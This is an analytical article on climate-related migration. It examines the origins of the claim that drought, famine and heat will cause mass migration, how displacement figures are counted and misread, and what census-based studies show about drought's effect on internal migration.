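# Climate Change and Mass Migration: Water Shortage, Famine, Heat and the Comparison with Deaths

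## What the claim says and the terms needed to judge it

Climate-related migration is the movement of people who leave home at least partly because of weather, climate or climate change. Most of them stay within their own country. Floods and storms drive people out within hours. Water shortage, failed harvests and heat mostly act more slowly, and they combine with wages, family ties, politics and war. Scientists and aid agencies have warned about such migration since the late 1980s. Their warnings led to the strong claim that water shortage, famine and heat will cause mass migration, and that this will be the main social consequence of climate change.

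The claim is hard to test because "main" is ambiguous. The main consequence could be the one that affects the most people. It could be the one that does the most harm to welfare, so that a death counts for more than a week in a shelter. Or it could be the one that adds most to long-run catastrophic risk, the chance of a disaster so large that humanity recovers slowly or never.

The answer may well differ between reach, harm and catastrophic risk. Water shortage reaches far more people than migration does. Tandon notes in *In-depth Q&A*, a guide to climate and migration for the news site Carbon Brief, that two-thirds of the world's people live with severe water scarcity for at least one month of the year, and the great majority of them have not moved because of it. The ranking by harm depends on what people lose and for how long. Ten million evacuations that end within days, for example, could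 easily do less damage than a hundred thousand deaths. Neither number is much help in judging catastrophic risk. A modest migration would matter a great deal if it made war between nuclear powers noticeably more likely, while a huge one would matter little if the receiving countries absorbed the newcomers over a few decades.

### Where the claim came from

People who make the claim often trace it to a remark in the 1990 first assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments. IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, quotes the remark as "one of the gravest effects of climate change may be those on human migration".

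That sentence does not appear in the IPCC's *Policymakers' summary* of the 1990 volume on impacts, which is milder. The summary says that changes in disease, water and food "could initiate large migrations of people", with social instability "in some areas", and that a one-metre rise in sea level would displace tens of millions. The chapter on settlements comes closer to the famous version. McLeman, Hevesi and Cadham (2025), in *Evolution of climate-related migration and displacement in IPCC reporting*, searched 28 IPCC reports for mentions of migration, displacement and refugees. They quote the chapter's warning that migration and resettlement could be "the most threatening short-term effects" of a changing climate on settlements. This is still much narrower than the modern claim, because it covers only the short term and ranks migration only among the effects on settlements.

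The evidence in 1990 was also limited. In the chapter, *Human settlement; the energy, transport and industrial sectors; human health; air quality*, Rouviere, Williams and colleagues acknowledged that there were few studies of the effects on communities, apart from some on sea-level rise. McLeman and colleagues trace the chapter's use of the term "environmental refugees" to one publication, one lecture and one speech.

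Later writers dropped the qualifiers. In *Migration and Climate Change*, a 2008 report for the International Organization for Migration, Brown reported the 1990 remark as a claim that the "greatest single impact" could be on migration. Brown also warned in the same passage, though, that repeating a popular forecast of 200 million migrants by 2050 does not make it more accurate. *In Search of Shelter*, published by the aid organisation CARE in 2009, states that the scale of movement "could vastly exceed anything that has occurred before".

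The catastrophic sense of the claim has a separate origin in the IPCC's 2001 assessment. One chapter listed seven large-scale "singularity" events that climate change might bring, and the seventh was the destabilisation of international order by environmental refugees, together with new conflicts. McLeman and colleagues note that later research found that the sources for this entry had limited reliability. By 2022 the IPCC was far more guarded. It concluded that a climate event can increase, reduce or redirect migration, and that most climate-related movement now takes place within countries.

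### Terms for movement and for hazards

Displacement is movement that people are forced into, within a country or across a border. Migration is a lasting change of residence that involves some choice. Best, Ober and McLeman (2025) make the same distinction in *People on the Move in a Changing Climate*, but real cases can be hard to classify. A family that leaves after its third dry year has chosen when to leave and perhaps where to go, but little else. Published totals often mix the two. The International Organization for Migration's definition of climate migration, which Tandon quotes, covers both people who "are obliged to leave" and those who "choose to do so", so readers have to check what a given number includes.

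The common phrase "climate refugee" is legally misleading. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people who cross a border because they fear persecution, and Best and colleagues point out that its definition does not apply to people forced to move by weather or climate.

Another frequent error is to treat the number of movements as the number of people displaced. The number of movements includes every forced move in a year, including repeat moves by the same person. Displaced people are those still living in displacement on a given date. Suppose a flood drives a family of five from home in June, they return, and a second flood drives them out in September. This adds ten movements to the year's total. If they are home again by 31 December, they are not counted among the people displaced on that date.

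Immobility means staying in a dangerous place, either by choice or because people cannot afford to leave or are barred from leaving. Counts of migrants may therefore miss the people in the worst position.

Hazards also differ in how fast they develop. Sudden-onset hazards (storms, floods, fires) strike within hours or days, while slow-onset hazards (drought, drying, rising average heat) build up over months or years. Migration figures are much better for sudden hazards, because an official can count the people in a shelter after a cyclone, but nobody can name the day on which a drying climate made a farmer leave. This makes the claim harder to test, since water shortage, famine and heat are mainly slow-onset.

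Drought, aridity and water scarcity have different meanings. Drought is a temporary shortage of water compared with what is normal for a place, so even a rainy country can have one. Aridity is a permanently dry climate. The Sahara is arid even when it is not in drought. Water scarcity means too little usable water to meet demand, whether because of low supply, high use or poor management. Lake Chad, on the edge of the Sahara, has shrunk over recent decades, which Tandon attributes to human-caused climate change, irrigation and growing demand for water. Blaming the climate for all of the shrinkage, and for everyone who moved because of it, would overstate the climate's role.

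For heat, researchers often use the human climate niche, the range of temperature and rainfall in which most people have historically lived. Projections of how many people will live outside the niche measure exposure to unusual conditions, not how many people will leave.

### One household and a failed rainy season

An invented example illustrates the possible outcomes. A family of six farms millet in a dry savanna: a couple, the husband's mother, a son of nineteen and two small children. They eat 1,200 kg of grain a year, 200 kg each, and harvest 1,300 kg in an ordinary year. This year the rains stop early and they harvest only 500 kg, 700 kg less than they need. Millet normally costs 30 cents a kilogram, but the price doubles because the neighbours need to buy it too. Buying the missing grain would cost $420. The family owns six goats, worth $50 each in a good year but only $25 now because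 everyone is selling.

The family might adapt where they are. If they resow early with a fast-ripening variety and harvest an extra 300 kg of grain, the gap falls to 400 kg, or $240. Selling the goats brings in $150, and selling vegetables from a plot beside the well brings in the other $90. Nobody moves, and the family eat all year but lose their savings.

The family might send the son to the city, selling two goats to pay his $40 bus fare. With one fewer person to feed, they are short 500 kg of food, which costs $300. The $25 a month he sends home covers this over a year. They keep four goats and can plant again next year.

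The same drought can cause either migration or displacement, a few weeks apart. When a whole family leaves and the father has a cousin with a spare room and a lead on a building job, most researchers would call it migration. It is displacement if the family walks to a relief camp after its grain runs out.

They might stay and become poorer. If they don't have the fare and can't borrow it, they sell all six goats for $150 and buy 250 kg of millet. They are still 450 kg short, so they eat less, then eat the seed they had kept for planting, and take the children out of any school that charges fees. Next year's harvest will be small even if the rains are good.

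Or, in that same year at home, hunger could weaken the grandmother and the younger child so much that they die of an infection both would normally survive.

Rouviere and colleagues described much of this range in 1990. They listed more efficient use of rainfall, new ways of cultivating, changes of diet, migration and abandonment of the land among farmers' responses to drought and land degradation. In the example, a researcher who counted only people who moved would record zero for both the family that coped and the family in which two people died. The son's departure would raise the migration figures, but it kept the others fed. So more migration can mean less harm, and a drought severe enough that people can't afford a bus fare can reduce migration while raising deaths.

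Moving still harms people in many cases, and often it harms and protects them at once. The son may sleep in a slum and lose the years in which he would have started his own farm. Moving can also put people in new danger. Tandon describes the Colombian town of Mocoa, where people who had fled violence elsewhere found cheap plots beside the rivers. In 2017 a landslide destroyed most of the town and killed more than 300 people, and 80% of those it affected had earlier fled the violence. The outcome seems to depend largely on how much choice people have. The IPCC concluded in 2022 that the more freely migrants can decide, the greater the potential benefits for the places they leave and the places they reach.

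It is also hard to tell whether climate change caused a move. A son who moves to the city after the rains fail might have gone anyway for the wages, and rains sometimes failed before the planet warmed. Best and colleagues prefer "climate-related migration" to "climate migration" for roughly this reason, since people rarely move because of only one thing. An estimate of migration caused by climate change has to compare the number of moves that happen with the number that would have happened without the warming, and the second number can't be observed.

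### Terms for deaths and catastrophes

Excess deaths are, similarly, deaths above the number expected without the event or the warming in question. Direct deaths are excess deaths from heat, extreme weather, disease and undernutrition, not from war or political collapse. Famine is the most severe class of food crisis, which experts declare when hunger, malnutrition and death rates all pass set thresholds. Famine deaths need a separate category so that they are not also counted as direct deaths. The two deaths in the household would count as direct deaths in an ordinary bad year and as famine deaths in a famine. If the father died in a civil war that followed the drought, his death would count as neither.

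In research on long-run risk, a global catastrophe is an event that does serious harm worldwide. Researchers often set the threshold at the death of at least a tenth of humanity, now roughly 800 million people. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Very few people expect migration alone to cause either. The serious worry is about indirect risk, the part of a catastrophic risk that arises because climate change makes something else, such as war, more likely.

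### How much warming to assume

Every estimate of future migration or deaths depends on the level of warming assumed. The latest official projection is in the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) Emissions Gap Report of 21 October 2026. Current policies would lead to warming of 2.8°C above pre-industrial temperatures by 2100, and even if countries fully delivered their latest pledges, warming would reach 2.6°C, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Warming averaged about 1.1°C over 2011–2020. Much less warming than projected is still possible, but it can no longer stay below 1.5°C throughout. Carbon Brief's staff report in *UNEP* (2026) that even in the lowest scenario for returning to that limit, warming peaks at about 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century.

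An emissions scenario is a consistent set of assumptions about future population, economic growth, energy and policy, and the greenhouse gas emissions that would follow from them. Climate models estimate how much warming those emissions would cause. The estimate depends on the assumptions holding and doesn't include a probability that they will.

Scenarios also go out of date. *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a UNEP executive summary reprinted by the blog Desdemona Despair, says that new pathways for cutting emissions are replacing those in the IPCC's last assessment. Most published work on migration and mortality predates the new pathways. The first thing to check about an alarming figure is how much warming it assumes. According to McLeman and colleagues, IPCC authors in 1995 estimated the cost of migration to the United States at 2.5°C of warming and at 10°C, which nobody now expects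 even with high emissions.

### The steps of the assessment

With the terms fixed, the claim breaks down into questions that evidence can answer:

1. How many people do weather and climate hazards displace now?
2. Does water shortage increase migration or reduce it, and by how much?
3. When a harvest fails, what leads to famine, who flees and who dies?
4. How does heat affect the decision to move?
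5. How many people might migrate by 2050 and 2100, and at what warming?
6. How many deaths would climate change cause, and how do they compare with the displacement?
7. Does climate-related migration lead to conflict?
8. How much should migration add to an estimate of long-run catastrophic risk?
9. Is migration the main consequence by reach, by harm or by catastrophic risk?

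## Counting the people already displaced

The leading source on displacement within countries is the Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre (IDMC), part of the Norwegian Refugee Council, an aid organisation. According to IDMC's *Global Report on Internal Displacement 2026* (2026), disasters caused 29.9 million movements in 2025, while conflict and violence caused 32.3 million. At the end of the year, 13.6 million people were still displaced by disasters and 68.6 million by conflict.

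Disasters and conflict caused roughly the same number of movements in 2025, but five times as many people were still displaced by conflict as by disasters. This is mainly because most people who flee a storm go home within days or weeks, while a war can keep them away for decades. These figures exclude anyone who crossed a border, and the disaster figures include earthquakes and tsunamis, which are unrelated to the climate.

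### How the centre builds its figures

IDMC mostly compiles records from other organisations, including national disaster agencies, the International Organization for Migration, other UN bodies and local media. For 2025 its staff reviewed more than 4,500 documents from 630 sources, compared them and consulted partners in the countries concerned. Between 2016 and 2024, the estimates for about a third of countries relied on a single primary source.

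Movements are easier to count than the people still displaced in December. An evacuation or a full shelter usually produces a report, but somebody has to follow the families after the emergency ends to find out who is still displaced. Where nobody has, IDMC may use a proxy such as destroyed housing. If a flood destroys 1,000 houses in a district where the average household has five members, an analyst might record 5,000 people as still displaced. Some of them will have rebuilt, and the figure leaves out people who can't return to houses that are still standing. IDMC acknowledges that proxies can make estimates too high or too low.

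Evacuations ahead of a hazard also count as displacement, because people leave home involuntarily. IDMC identified 2.4 million such evacuations in 2025 and calls this a significant underestimate. National statistics tend to cover damaged houses and people in shelters, but rarely include people who left beforehand.

The data got worse in 2025, partly because donors cut funding. Less information was available in 15% of the countries and territories that IDMC monitors, three times the share affected in 2024. The International Organization for Migration carried out fewer rounds of assessment in 19 of the 26 countries where it had worked the year before, and none in 11 of them. Nigeria's first nationwide assessment of disaster displacement took place in 2024, and nobody repeated it in 2025. A fall in the recorded figure for a country like Nigeria could therefore result from fewer floods or from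 less data collection.

The figures also leave out people who lose their homes and have nowhere to go. Two earthquakes in Afghanistan in 2025 killed about 2,000 people. The first alone destroyed nearly 6,800 homes, yet IDMC recorded fewer than 8,200 movements for both, barely more than one per home destroyed in the first. Many of those affected were already living in makeshift conditions and stayed because they had no safe alternative. This is another example of immobility, and the displacement figure alone would make the earthquakes seem fairly minor.

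### Ten years of totals

IDMC's series, in millions, runs as follows.

| Year | Disaster movements | Conflict movements | People displaced at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 24.2 | 8.3 | 38.9 |
| 2017 | 18.7 | 11.8 | 39.4 |
| 2018 | 17.5 | 10.8 | 40.6 |
| 2019 | 25.3 | 8.5 | 49.1 |
| 2020 | 31.0 | 9.8 | 54.1 |
| 2021 | 23.7 | 14.4 | 58.1 |
| 2022 | 32.6 | 28.5 | 69.8 |
| 2023 | 26.8 | 20.7 | 75.0 |
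| 2024 | 45.8 | 20.2 | 83.5 |
| 2025 | 29.9 | 32.3 | 82.2 |

The last column leaves out people displaced by disasters before 2019, so part of the jump in that year comes from the change in what is counted. Over the decade, disasters caused about 276 million movements and conflict about 165 million. But disasters account for only a sixth of the people still displaced at the end of 2025.

Disaster movements averaged 23.3 million a year in the first half of the decade and 31.8 million in the second. The series doesn't show that warming caused this rise of about a third. Annual totals range from 17.5 million to 45.8 million, and without the exceptional year of 2024 the later average drops to 28.3 million. Some of the rise also comes from improved data collection, according to IDMC's *Countdown to 2030*. Better warning systems raise the total too, because timely evacuations save lives but count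 as movements.

The number of people still displaced by disasters has the same weakness. It rose by 37% in 2025, to 13.6 million, even though disasters caused far fewer movements than in 2024. The main reason seems to be a new countrywide assessment in Bangladesh, which found 5 million people still displaced by disasters, some of them for years. That is more than the global increase of about 3.7 million.

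### Storms, floods and the near-absence of drought

Weather-related hazards caused 27.2 million of the 29.9 million disaster movements in 2025. Storms caused 17.9 million and floods 7.9 million, together 95% of the weather-related total. Wildfires added 694,000 and droughts 529,000. IDMC gives no separate figure for extreme temperatures, which it groups with landslides and other wet mass movements in a residual category totaling 144,000.

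Drought's share is therefore 529,000 divided by 27.2 million, or about 2%. Adding the whole residual group, as if heat had caused all of it, raises the share only to 2.5%. This counts against the claim that water shortage, famine and heat drive mass migration, because storms and floods caused the vast majority of the recorded displacement. The Philippines alone accounted for 10.7 million of all disaster movements, mostly because of typhoons.

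The 2% is a poor measure of how much drought matters, because officials struggle to count departures from slow-onset hazards. People who leave because of a drought usually go one by one over months, often to look for work. If officials record them at all, it is usually as economic migrants. The nineteen-year-old in the earlier example, who took a bus to the city after the millet failed, would not appear among the 529,000. IDMC notes that slow-onset hazards often go under-reported because national disaster agencies tend to treat them as development problems or as secondary. Reduced reporting also explains part of the drop in recorded drought displacement in Africa in 2025.

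Drought displacement may also last longer than flood displacement, but an annual count of movements doesn't show how long people stay displaced. Iraq recorded only 16,000 drought movements in 2025, about 5% of all disaster movements in the Middle East and North Africa. But around 186,000 people in Iraq were still displaced by drought at the end of the year, 90% of all the people still displaced by disasters in the region. Floods in Yemen caused most of the region's disaster movements, yet far fewer people there were counted as still displaced by disasters at the end of the year. Part of this difference may arise because it is hard to separate displacement by disaster from displacement by war in Yemen. Riverbank erosion, another slow process, forced about 80,000 people from their homes in one district of West Bengal, and none of them could return because the land was gone.

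Nobody knows how large the undercount is. If the true number of drought movements were ten times the recorded number, it would be 5.3 million, still below the figure for floods. At twenty times, it would be 10.6 million, which is above the flood figure. Displacement records can't be used to tell which multiple is closer to the truth, so researchers use censuses and household surveys, which can pick up a change of residence whatever its cause.

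### From weather to climate change

Although nobody can observe how many people a storm would have displaced in a cooler world, researchers can estimate the number with a model.

Mester, Vogt and colleagues (2023), in *Human displacements from Tropical Cyclone Idai attributable to climate change*, did this for a single storm. Idai made landfall in March 2019 near Beira, a port in Mozambique with more than 530,000 inhabitants. It killed over 600 people in the country and caused 478,000 displacements, according to IDMC's database. The calculation goes as follows:

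1. Remove the change in climate from the storm. The researchers lowered the sea by 6.5 to 17 cm, the range of estimates for the rise due to warming since 1900. They also cut Idai's wind speeds by 10%, based on the observed strengthening of cyclones in the southern Indian Ocean.
2. Simulate the coastal flood twice, once with the real sea level and winds and once with the reduced ones. Satellite images supplied the extent of the flooding inland, which the researchers left the same in both versions.
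3. Lay the flood maps over a population map and count the people in places where the water was at least a metre deep.
4. Convert people in deep water into displaced people. Not everyone in a flooded area leaves, so the researchers divided the recorded displacements by the number of people flooded in the real storm. They then applied this ratio to the weaker storm.

In symbols, D₀ is the recorded number of displacements, A₀ the number of people flooded in the real storm and A₁ the number flooded in the weaker one. The number of displacements without climate change is then

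D₁ = D₀ × A₁ / A₀.

The published results imply that about 1.26 million people were in deep water (A₀), so roughly 38 were displaced for every 100 of them. At the upper end of the main estimate, the weaker storm floods 39,300 fewer people, which means about 14,900 fewer displacements (39,300 × 0.38).

Mester and colleagues estimate that climate change caused 12,600 to 14,900 additional displacements, an increase of 2.7% to 3.2%. Stronger winds, which push more water ashore, contributed about twice as much as sea level rise. The increase is small because climate change mainly made the flooding deeper and left the flooded area much the same.

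The result depends on the assumptions about who was displaced. When the researchers also counted people in shallower water, the increase was as high as 13.4%. When they added people exposed to winds above 50 metres per second, climate change accounted for 21.7% to 23.4% of the displacements. Much of that last jump comes from setting the cut-off at 50. The strongest simulated wind outside the flooded area was 51.5 metres per second in the real storm and 46.3 in the weaker one, so the weaker storm's count includes no one exposed to wind alone.

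The main estimate leaves out any effect of warming on rainfall and river flooding, which probably makes it too low, since more than 600 mm of rain fell upstream of Beira. But it could also be too high, because climate models suggest that warming so far has strengthened cyclones in this ocean by only about 3%, a third of the amount assumed. The researchers also didn't try to show that greenhouse gases caused the whole observed trend in wind speed, and some of it could be natural variation.

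The 3% describes one cyclone on one coast, so it can't be applied to the world's 27.2 million weather-related movements. Warming may have made a much larger difference to some floods and fires and none to others. But the study does show that it would be wrong to attribute all 478,000 displacements to climate change just because a cyclone caused them.

### Common mistakes with the figures

Hurricane Melissa, which crossed the Caribbean in October 2025, shows why evacuations need to be counted separately. Cuba evacuated 735,000 people before the storm arrived and reported no deaths. About 2,700 people there were still displaced at the end of the year. The hurricane was stronger when it hit Jamaica, where few people had evacuated beforehand. It caused 279,000 movements there, and around 279,000 people were still displaced in December. Counting movements makes Cuba look more than twice as badly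 affected as Jamaica, even though about a hundred times as many people remained displaced in Jamaica.

Some of the largest displacements in the 2025 data were similarly brief. Chile's 1.5 million movements came almost entirely from a tsunami alert after an earthquake off Russia on 29 July, and authorities had lifted all the alerts by the morning of 31 July. About 10 million of the 32.3 million conflict movements were departures from Tehran during a twelve-day war, after which IDMC assumed that everyone had returned. Its estimate is uncertain because a telecommunications blackout made the numbers hard to confirm.

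Jamaica also shows why adding movements to the number of displaced people is a mistake. Its 279,000 movements were largely made by the same 279,000 people counted as displaced, so a total of 558,000 would count most of them twice. Adding the global figures of 29.9 million movements and 13.6 million displaced people makes the same mistake, and also mixes in people who fled in earlier years.

A related mistake is to report movements as people. In *No Escape II* (2025), the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, estimated that weather-related disasters had caused some 250 million internal displacements over a decade. An article from ASIS International, a security industry association, is headlined *Climate Disasters Displaced 250 Million People During the Last Decade*, which replaces displacements with people and weather-related disasters with climate disasters. The true number of people must be lower, possibly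 much lower, because storms often hit the same places again and the same person can be displaced more than once. In November 2025, two typhoons struck the Philippines within days of each other and caused 3.2 million and 3.6 million movements there.

Writers also cite displacement totals for all causes when discussing climate change. *Climate and displacement of people*, Redmond-King's briefing for a British climate think tank, opens with the fact that one in 67 people worldwide has had to flee home and calls climate change a growing cause. The underlying total, nearly 123 million people in 2024, consists mainly of those uprooted by war, violence and persecution. Redmond-King is more careful later, noting that most displaced people travel fairly short distances and that many experts see no evidence yet of mass long-distance migration caused by climate change.

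The most prominent recent figure is especially easy to misread as a count of people displaced by the climate. In November 2026, shortly before the COP31 climate summit, UNHCR reported that nearly 90 million forcibly displaced people live in countries exposed to drought, floods and extreme heat (The Straits Times, *90 million displaced people at risk from climate threats*, 2026). The previous year's report shows how UNHCR reaches such a figure. It started with the 117 million people displaced by war, violence and persecution, and found that 86 million of them were in countries with high or extreme exposure to climate hazards. A family that fled fighting in Sudan and now lives in Chad is therefore counted even if it has never experienced a flood or drought.

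The number has not grown much. UNHCR also estimated it at 90 million in 2024. Because the exposure rating applies to whole countries, the figure doesn't measure how many of the displaced live on a flood plain or in the hottest districts.

It does point to a real danger that people who have already fled may have to flee again. Floods drove 20,000 refugees out of the camps at Dadaab in Kenya in early 2024. In Global Issues' *‘No Escape’ for refugees on the frontlines of the climate crisis* (2026), a Sudanese woman living in a settlement in eastern Chad describes walking farther to fetch water in the dry season, when her family needs more of it. War drove her from Darfur, and counts of displaced people cannot show whether a changing climate makes such wars more likely.

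## Measuring how water shortage affects migration

Researchers mostly study the effect of water shortage on migration with censuses, which record where people lived one or five years earlier. Simply comparing dry places with wet ones would be misleading, because wealth also affects where people move. According to *World's human migration patterns in 2000–2019 unveiled by high-resolution data*, many of the regions that gained migrants in those two decades were dry, including cities on the Arabian Peninsula and in arid parts of North America and Australia. These regions were also rich, and people from Asia and Africa moved to Qatar and Saudi Arabia for work despite the dry climate.

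### Comparing a region with itself

The standard method avoids this problem by comparing each region with itself. It tests whether more people leave a region after unusually dry years than after wetter ones. In its simplest form, the regression is

Mᵣₜ = β Dᵣₜ + αᵣ + τₜ + εᵣₜ.

Mᵣₜ is the share of people who leave region r in period t. Dᵣₜ is how much drier the region was in that period than its own long-run average, usually measured in standard deviations. (If rainfall follows a bell curve, about one year in six is at least one standard deviation drier than average.) The region fixed effect, αᵣ, is a constant that accounts for whatever stays the same in a region, such as poor soil or a tradition of leaving. The period fixed effect, τₜ, accounts for whatever changes everywhere at once, such as cheaper transport. The error term, εᵣₜ, covers everything else. The coefficient β is the change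 in out-migration associated with one extra standard deviation of dryness.

In an invented example, rainfall in a hill region is normal in the 1980s and one standard deviation below normal in the 1990s, and the share of people leaving each year rises from 2.0% to 2.6%. In a second region, on a plain, rainfall stays normal and the share rises from 1.0% to 1.4%. The rise on the plain suggests that 0.4 points of the rise in the hills would have happened without the drought, so β is the remaining 0.2 points. Attributing the whole 1.2-point gap between the regions in the 1990s to drought would give an estimate six times as large.

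The coefficient measures a causal effect only if dry spells, once the fixed effects are in place, are unrelated to the other things that make people leave. This is plausible for rainfall, which migrants can't influence. But β is easy to over-read:

- It measures the response to dryness from any cause. To get the effect of climate change, a researcher also has to estimate how much of the dryness came from warming.
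- It measures the response to unusual dryness. People may react differently to a slow, permanent drying, either because they adapt or because their savings eventually run out.
- It leaves out anything a drought does to every region at once, such as raising the world price of grain, because the period effects absorb it.
- It is an average. A β of zero could mean that nobody reacted, or that some families fled while others cancelled a move they could no longer afford.

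### What the World Bank's 10% measures

The most quoted figures come from *Ebb and Flow*, a World Bank report by Zaveri, Russ and colleagues (2021). They used two datasets that readers often confuse. One contains the census records of 442 million people, from 189 censuses in 64 countries between 1960 and 2015. The researchers trained a random forest, a machine-learning model built from many decision trees, on these records to predict who migrates. Dry spells were on average slightly less useful predictors than education, and both were less useful than age and household size. Zaveri and colleagues note that these results are not causal.

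The main findings come from the other dataset, which covers about 150 countries from 1970 to 2000 and divides the land into squares about 56 km across. Because nobody counted the migrants in each square, the compilers estimated net migration by taking population growth, subtracting births and adding back deaths. If a square grew by 5,000 people and had 9,000 births and 3,000 deaths, then 1,000 more people must have left than arrived. Any error in the population, birth or death figures therefore makes the migration estimate wrong too. If the compilers had overestimated births by 500, their figure for net departures would have been 500 too high.

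Zaveri and colleagues then counted the dry years in each decade, when a square's rainfall was at least one standard deviation below its average, and the wet years, when it was at least one above. Each additional dry year in a decade led a net 0.3% to 0.4% of the population to leave. In the most heavily farmed squares, the figure was about 1%. The effect of a wet year was a fifth as large.

This ratio is the source of the common statement that water shortage moves five times as many people as excess water. But "excess water" here means a year of high rainfall, which is different from a flood. Such years raise crop yields by about 8% on average, and a river can burst its banks in a year with ordinary rainfall. So the ratio doesn't contradict the displacement records, where floods account for far more displacement than droughts. The ratio also isn't very robust, in my reading of the estimates,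 because the effect of wet years is hard to distinguish from zero, and dividing by a number near zero means that small changes in the data can change the ratio a lot.

Dry years explain 10% of the rise in the out-migration rate between 1970 and 2000, not 10% of all migration. Suppose that 5% of people left their square in the 1970s and 6% in the 1990s. Dry years would then account for 0.1 points of the one-point rise, or one in sixty of the people who left in the 1990s. The 10% figure doesn't cover anything after 2000, and it includes droughts that would have happened without any warming.

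The key messages on the web page for the World Bank's *Ebb and Flow* (2021) shorten this to "10% of the rise in global migration" and omit the dates. The same page describes the report as an analysis of the 189 censuses, so a reader would naturally assume that the 10% came from the censuses.

### Counting moves between provinces

*Drought and aridity influence internal migration worldwide* (Hoffmann, Abel and colleagues, 2024) uses census data to estimate how drought affects migration within countries. It covers 107,840 migration flows in 72 countries between 1960 and 2016, where a flow is the number of people who moved from one province or state to another. Drought and aridity increased internal migration, especially from areas that were already very dry and from rural areas that depend on farming.

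Their working paper, *Climate Change, Aridity, and Internal Migration* (2023), gives the details. It uses a slightly different set of 107,916 flows, so the published effect sizes may not be identical. The model is

Mᵢⱼₜ = exp(β Cᵢₜ + controls + αᵢ + δⱼ + τₜ),

where Mᵢⱼₜ is the annual rate of migration from region i to region j, and Cᵢₜ is dryness in region i over the ten years before the census. The controls are the distance between the regions, whether they share a border, and whether the census asked about the past year or the past five. Origin and destination each have a fixed effect, and each part of the world has its own effect for every decade.

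A one-standard-deviation increase in aridity raised out-migration by 6.6%, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.4% to 9.9%. Three other drought measures gave increases of between 4.9% and 7.2%. These are percentages of the existing rate, so if 2% of people normally leave each year, that rises to about 2.13%, not 8.6%.

The researchers also ran a placebo test, checking whether dryness in the ten years *after* a census was related to the migration recorded before it. They found no significant relationship. If a slow trend had been causing both drying and migration, future dryness would probably have predicted past migration.

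The effect varies widely by region. It was 59% in Southern Europe, 42% in South Asia and 30% in the Middle East and North Africa, but only 11% in South America and 4% in sub-Saharan Africa. In Central America and the Caribbean, migration was lower in drier periods. The three largest estimates are less well supported than the one for sub-Saharan Africa, because they come from only three, two and three countries respectively, while the African estimate comes from nineteen.

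Censuses also miss a lot of movement. The nineteen-year-old who took the bus to the city would count in this study only if the city was in another province and he was still away on census day. The study leaves out moves for seasonal work, moves within a province and moves abroad.

### Turning an average effect into people

A broader average comes from Hoffmann, Dimitrova and colleagues, who in 2020 published *A Meta-Analysis of Country-Level Studies on Environmental Change and Migration*. They pooled 1,803 estimates from 30 studies. Because the studies used different units, they rescaled each coefficient:

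standardised effect = β × (standard deviation of the environmental measure ÷ standard deviation of migration).

On average, migration rose by 0.021 standard deviations when environmental conditions changed by one standard deviation (95% confidence interval about 0.018 to 0.024). About 23% of the estimates were significantly positive and 5.5% significantly negative. The average covers temperature and sudden disasters as well as rainfall, and 88% of the estimates concern international migration, so it is only a rough guide to how drought affects migration within a country.

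In a hypothetical district of one million people, 20,000 leave in an average year, with a standard deviation of 5,000. An effect of 0.021 means that a change of one standard deviation in conditions adds 0.021 × 5,000, or 105, departures. If the standard deviation of departures were 20,000, the same change would add 420. The standard deviation is large in the original studies because they pool countries with very different levels of migration.

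The other estimates give larger numbers for the same district.

| Estimate | Change in conditions | Additional departures |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, meta-analysis | One standard deviation, for a year | About 105 that year |
| Zaveri and colleagues | One more dry year in a decade | 3,000 to 4,000 over the decade, net of arrivals |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, working paper | A decade more arid by one standard deviation | About 1,300 a year, or 13,000 over the decade |

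Around 200,000 people would leave this district in a decade anyway, so even by the largest estimate, water shortage would increase departures by less than 7%. The effect could be much bigger where most people depend on farming. If each additional dry year caused 1% of the population to leave, and these effects added up, four such years would displace 40,000 people from a heavily farmed district of one million.

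### Why the poorest may be unable to leave

In 2011 the British government's Foresight project published *Migration and Global Environmental Change*, which argued that worse conditions do not always lead to more migration, because environmental change can deprive people of the money and contacts they need to move. The report said that many of the people in most danger could therefore end up trapped.

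The drought gave the millet-farming family's son more reason to leave but also made the trip harder to afford, because the price of a goat halved while his bus fare did not.

Later data broadly support the Foresight argument. Zaveri and colleagues found that dry years increased out-migration from the richer half of countries by income but had no discernible effect in the poorer half. Wet years increased migration from the poorer countries, perhaps because a good harvest pays for the journey. The World Bank summarises the difference by saying that residents of poor countries are four times less likely to move.

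This comparison classifies people by the average income of their country, so it can't show which households stay. Research in Mexico provides better evidence. *Compound impacts from droughts and structural vulnerability on human mobility* reports that drought increased internal migration most among households of moderate wealth. The increase was smaller among the poorest, probably because they couldn't borrow the money to move.

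Bryan, Chowdhury and Mobarak (2014), whose work Zaveri and colleagues describe, tested the role of money directly in an experiment that offered poor rural families in Bangladesh $11.50 each. Migration rose by 22 percentage points, which is strong evidence that small costs keep people at home. The experiment didn't test whether drought makes those costs harder to pay.

In the working paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, people in wealthier regions responded more strongly to drying across the whole sample, but within any one country the response was stronger in the relatively poor regions. Both can be true if most of the people who leave come from the poorer provinces of countries where an ordinary family can still afford to move. The meta-analysis is consistent with this. Samples made up entirely of low-income countries gave effects 0.074 standard deviations lower than samples with no low-income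 countries, a difference more than three times the average effect.

However, people who stay during a water shortage are not necessarily trapped. Farmers without formal title may fear losing their land if they leave. Drought can increase demand for farm labour as people try to save the crop, and food aid or jobs at a nearby factory can make leaving unnecessary. A coefficient of zero is consistent with all of these explanations, so researchers usually have to ask people why they stayed.

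*To what extent do climatic stressors drive human mobility*, a 2025 review of case studies from the world's drylands, found little research on immobility and a heavy concentration of studies on China, the United States and Mexico. According to United Nations University's summary of the review, *Between moving, staying or being immobile*, climate stress influenced whether people moved or stayed in 91% of 81 studies. That figure is a share of studies, so it doesn't show how strong the effect was or how many people it affected.

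### Irrigation, groundwater and management

Most of these studies measure rainfall or aridity, which is not the same as water scarcity. Scarcity also depends on access to other sources, so a farmer may barely notice a dry year if a canal supplies the farm, or may run short in a wet year because a well has failed.

Zaveri and colleagues found that an additional dry year drove about 0.4% of the population out of squares with little irrigation, and roughly a third as much out of squares with extensive irrigation. Heavy forest cover halved the effect, probably because people can gather and sell forest products when crops fail. In Mexico, too, migration responded to repeated drought only in communities with little irrigation.

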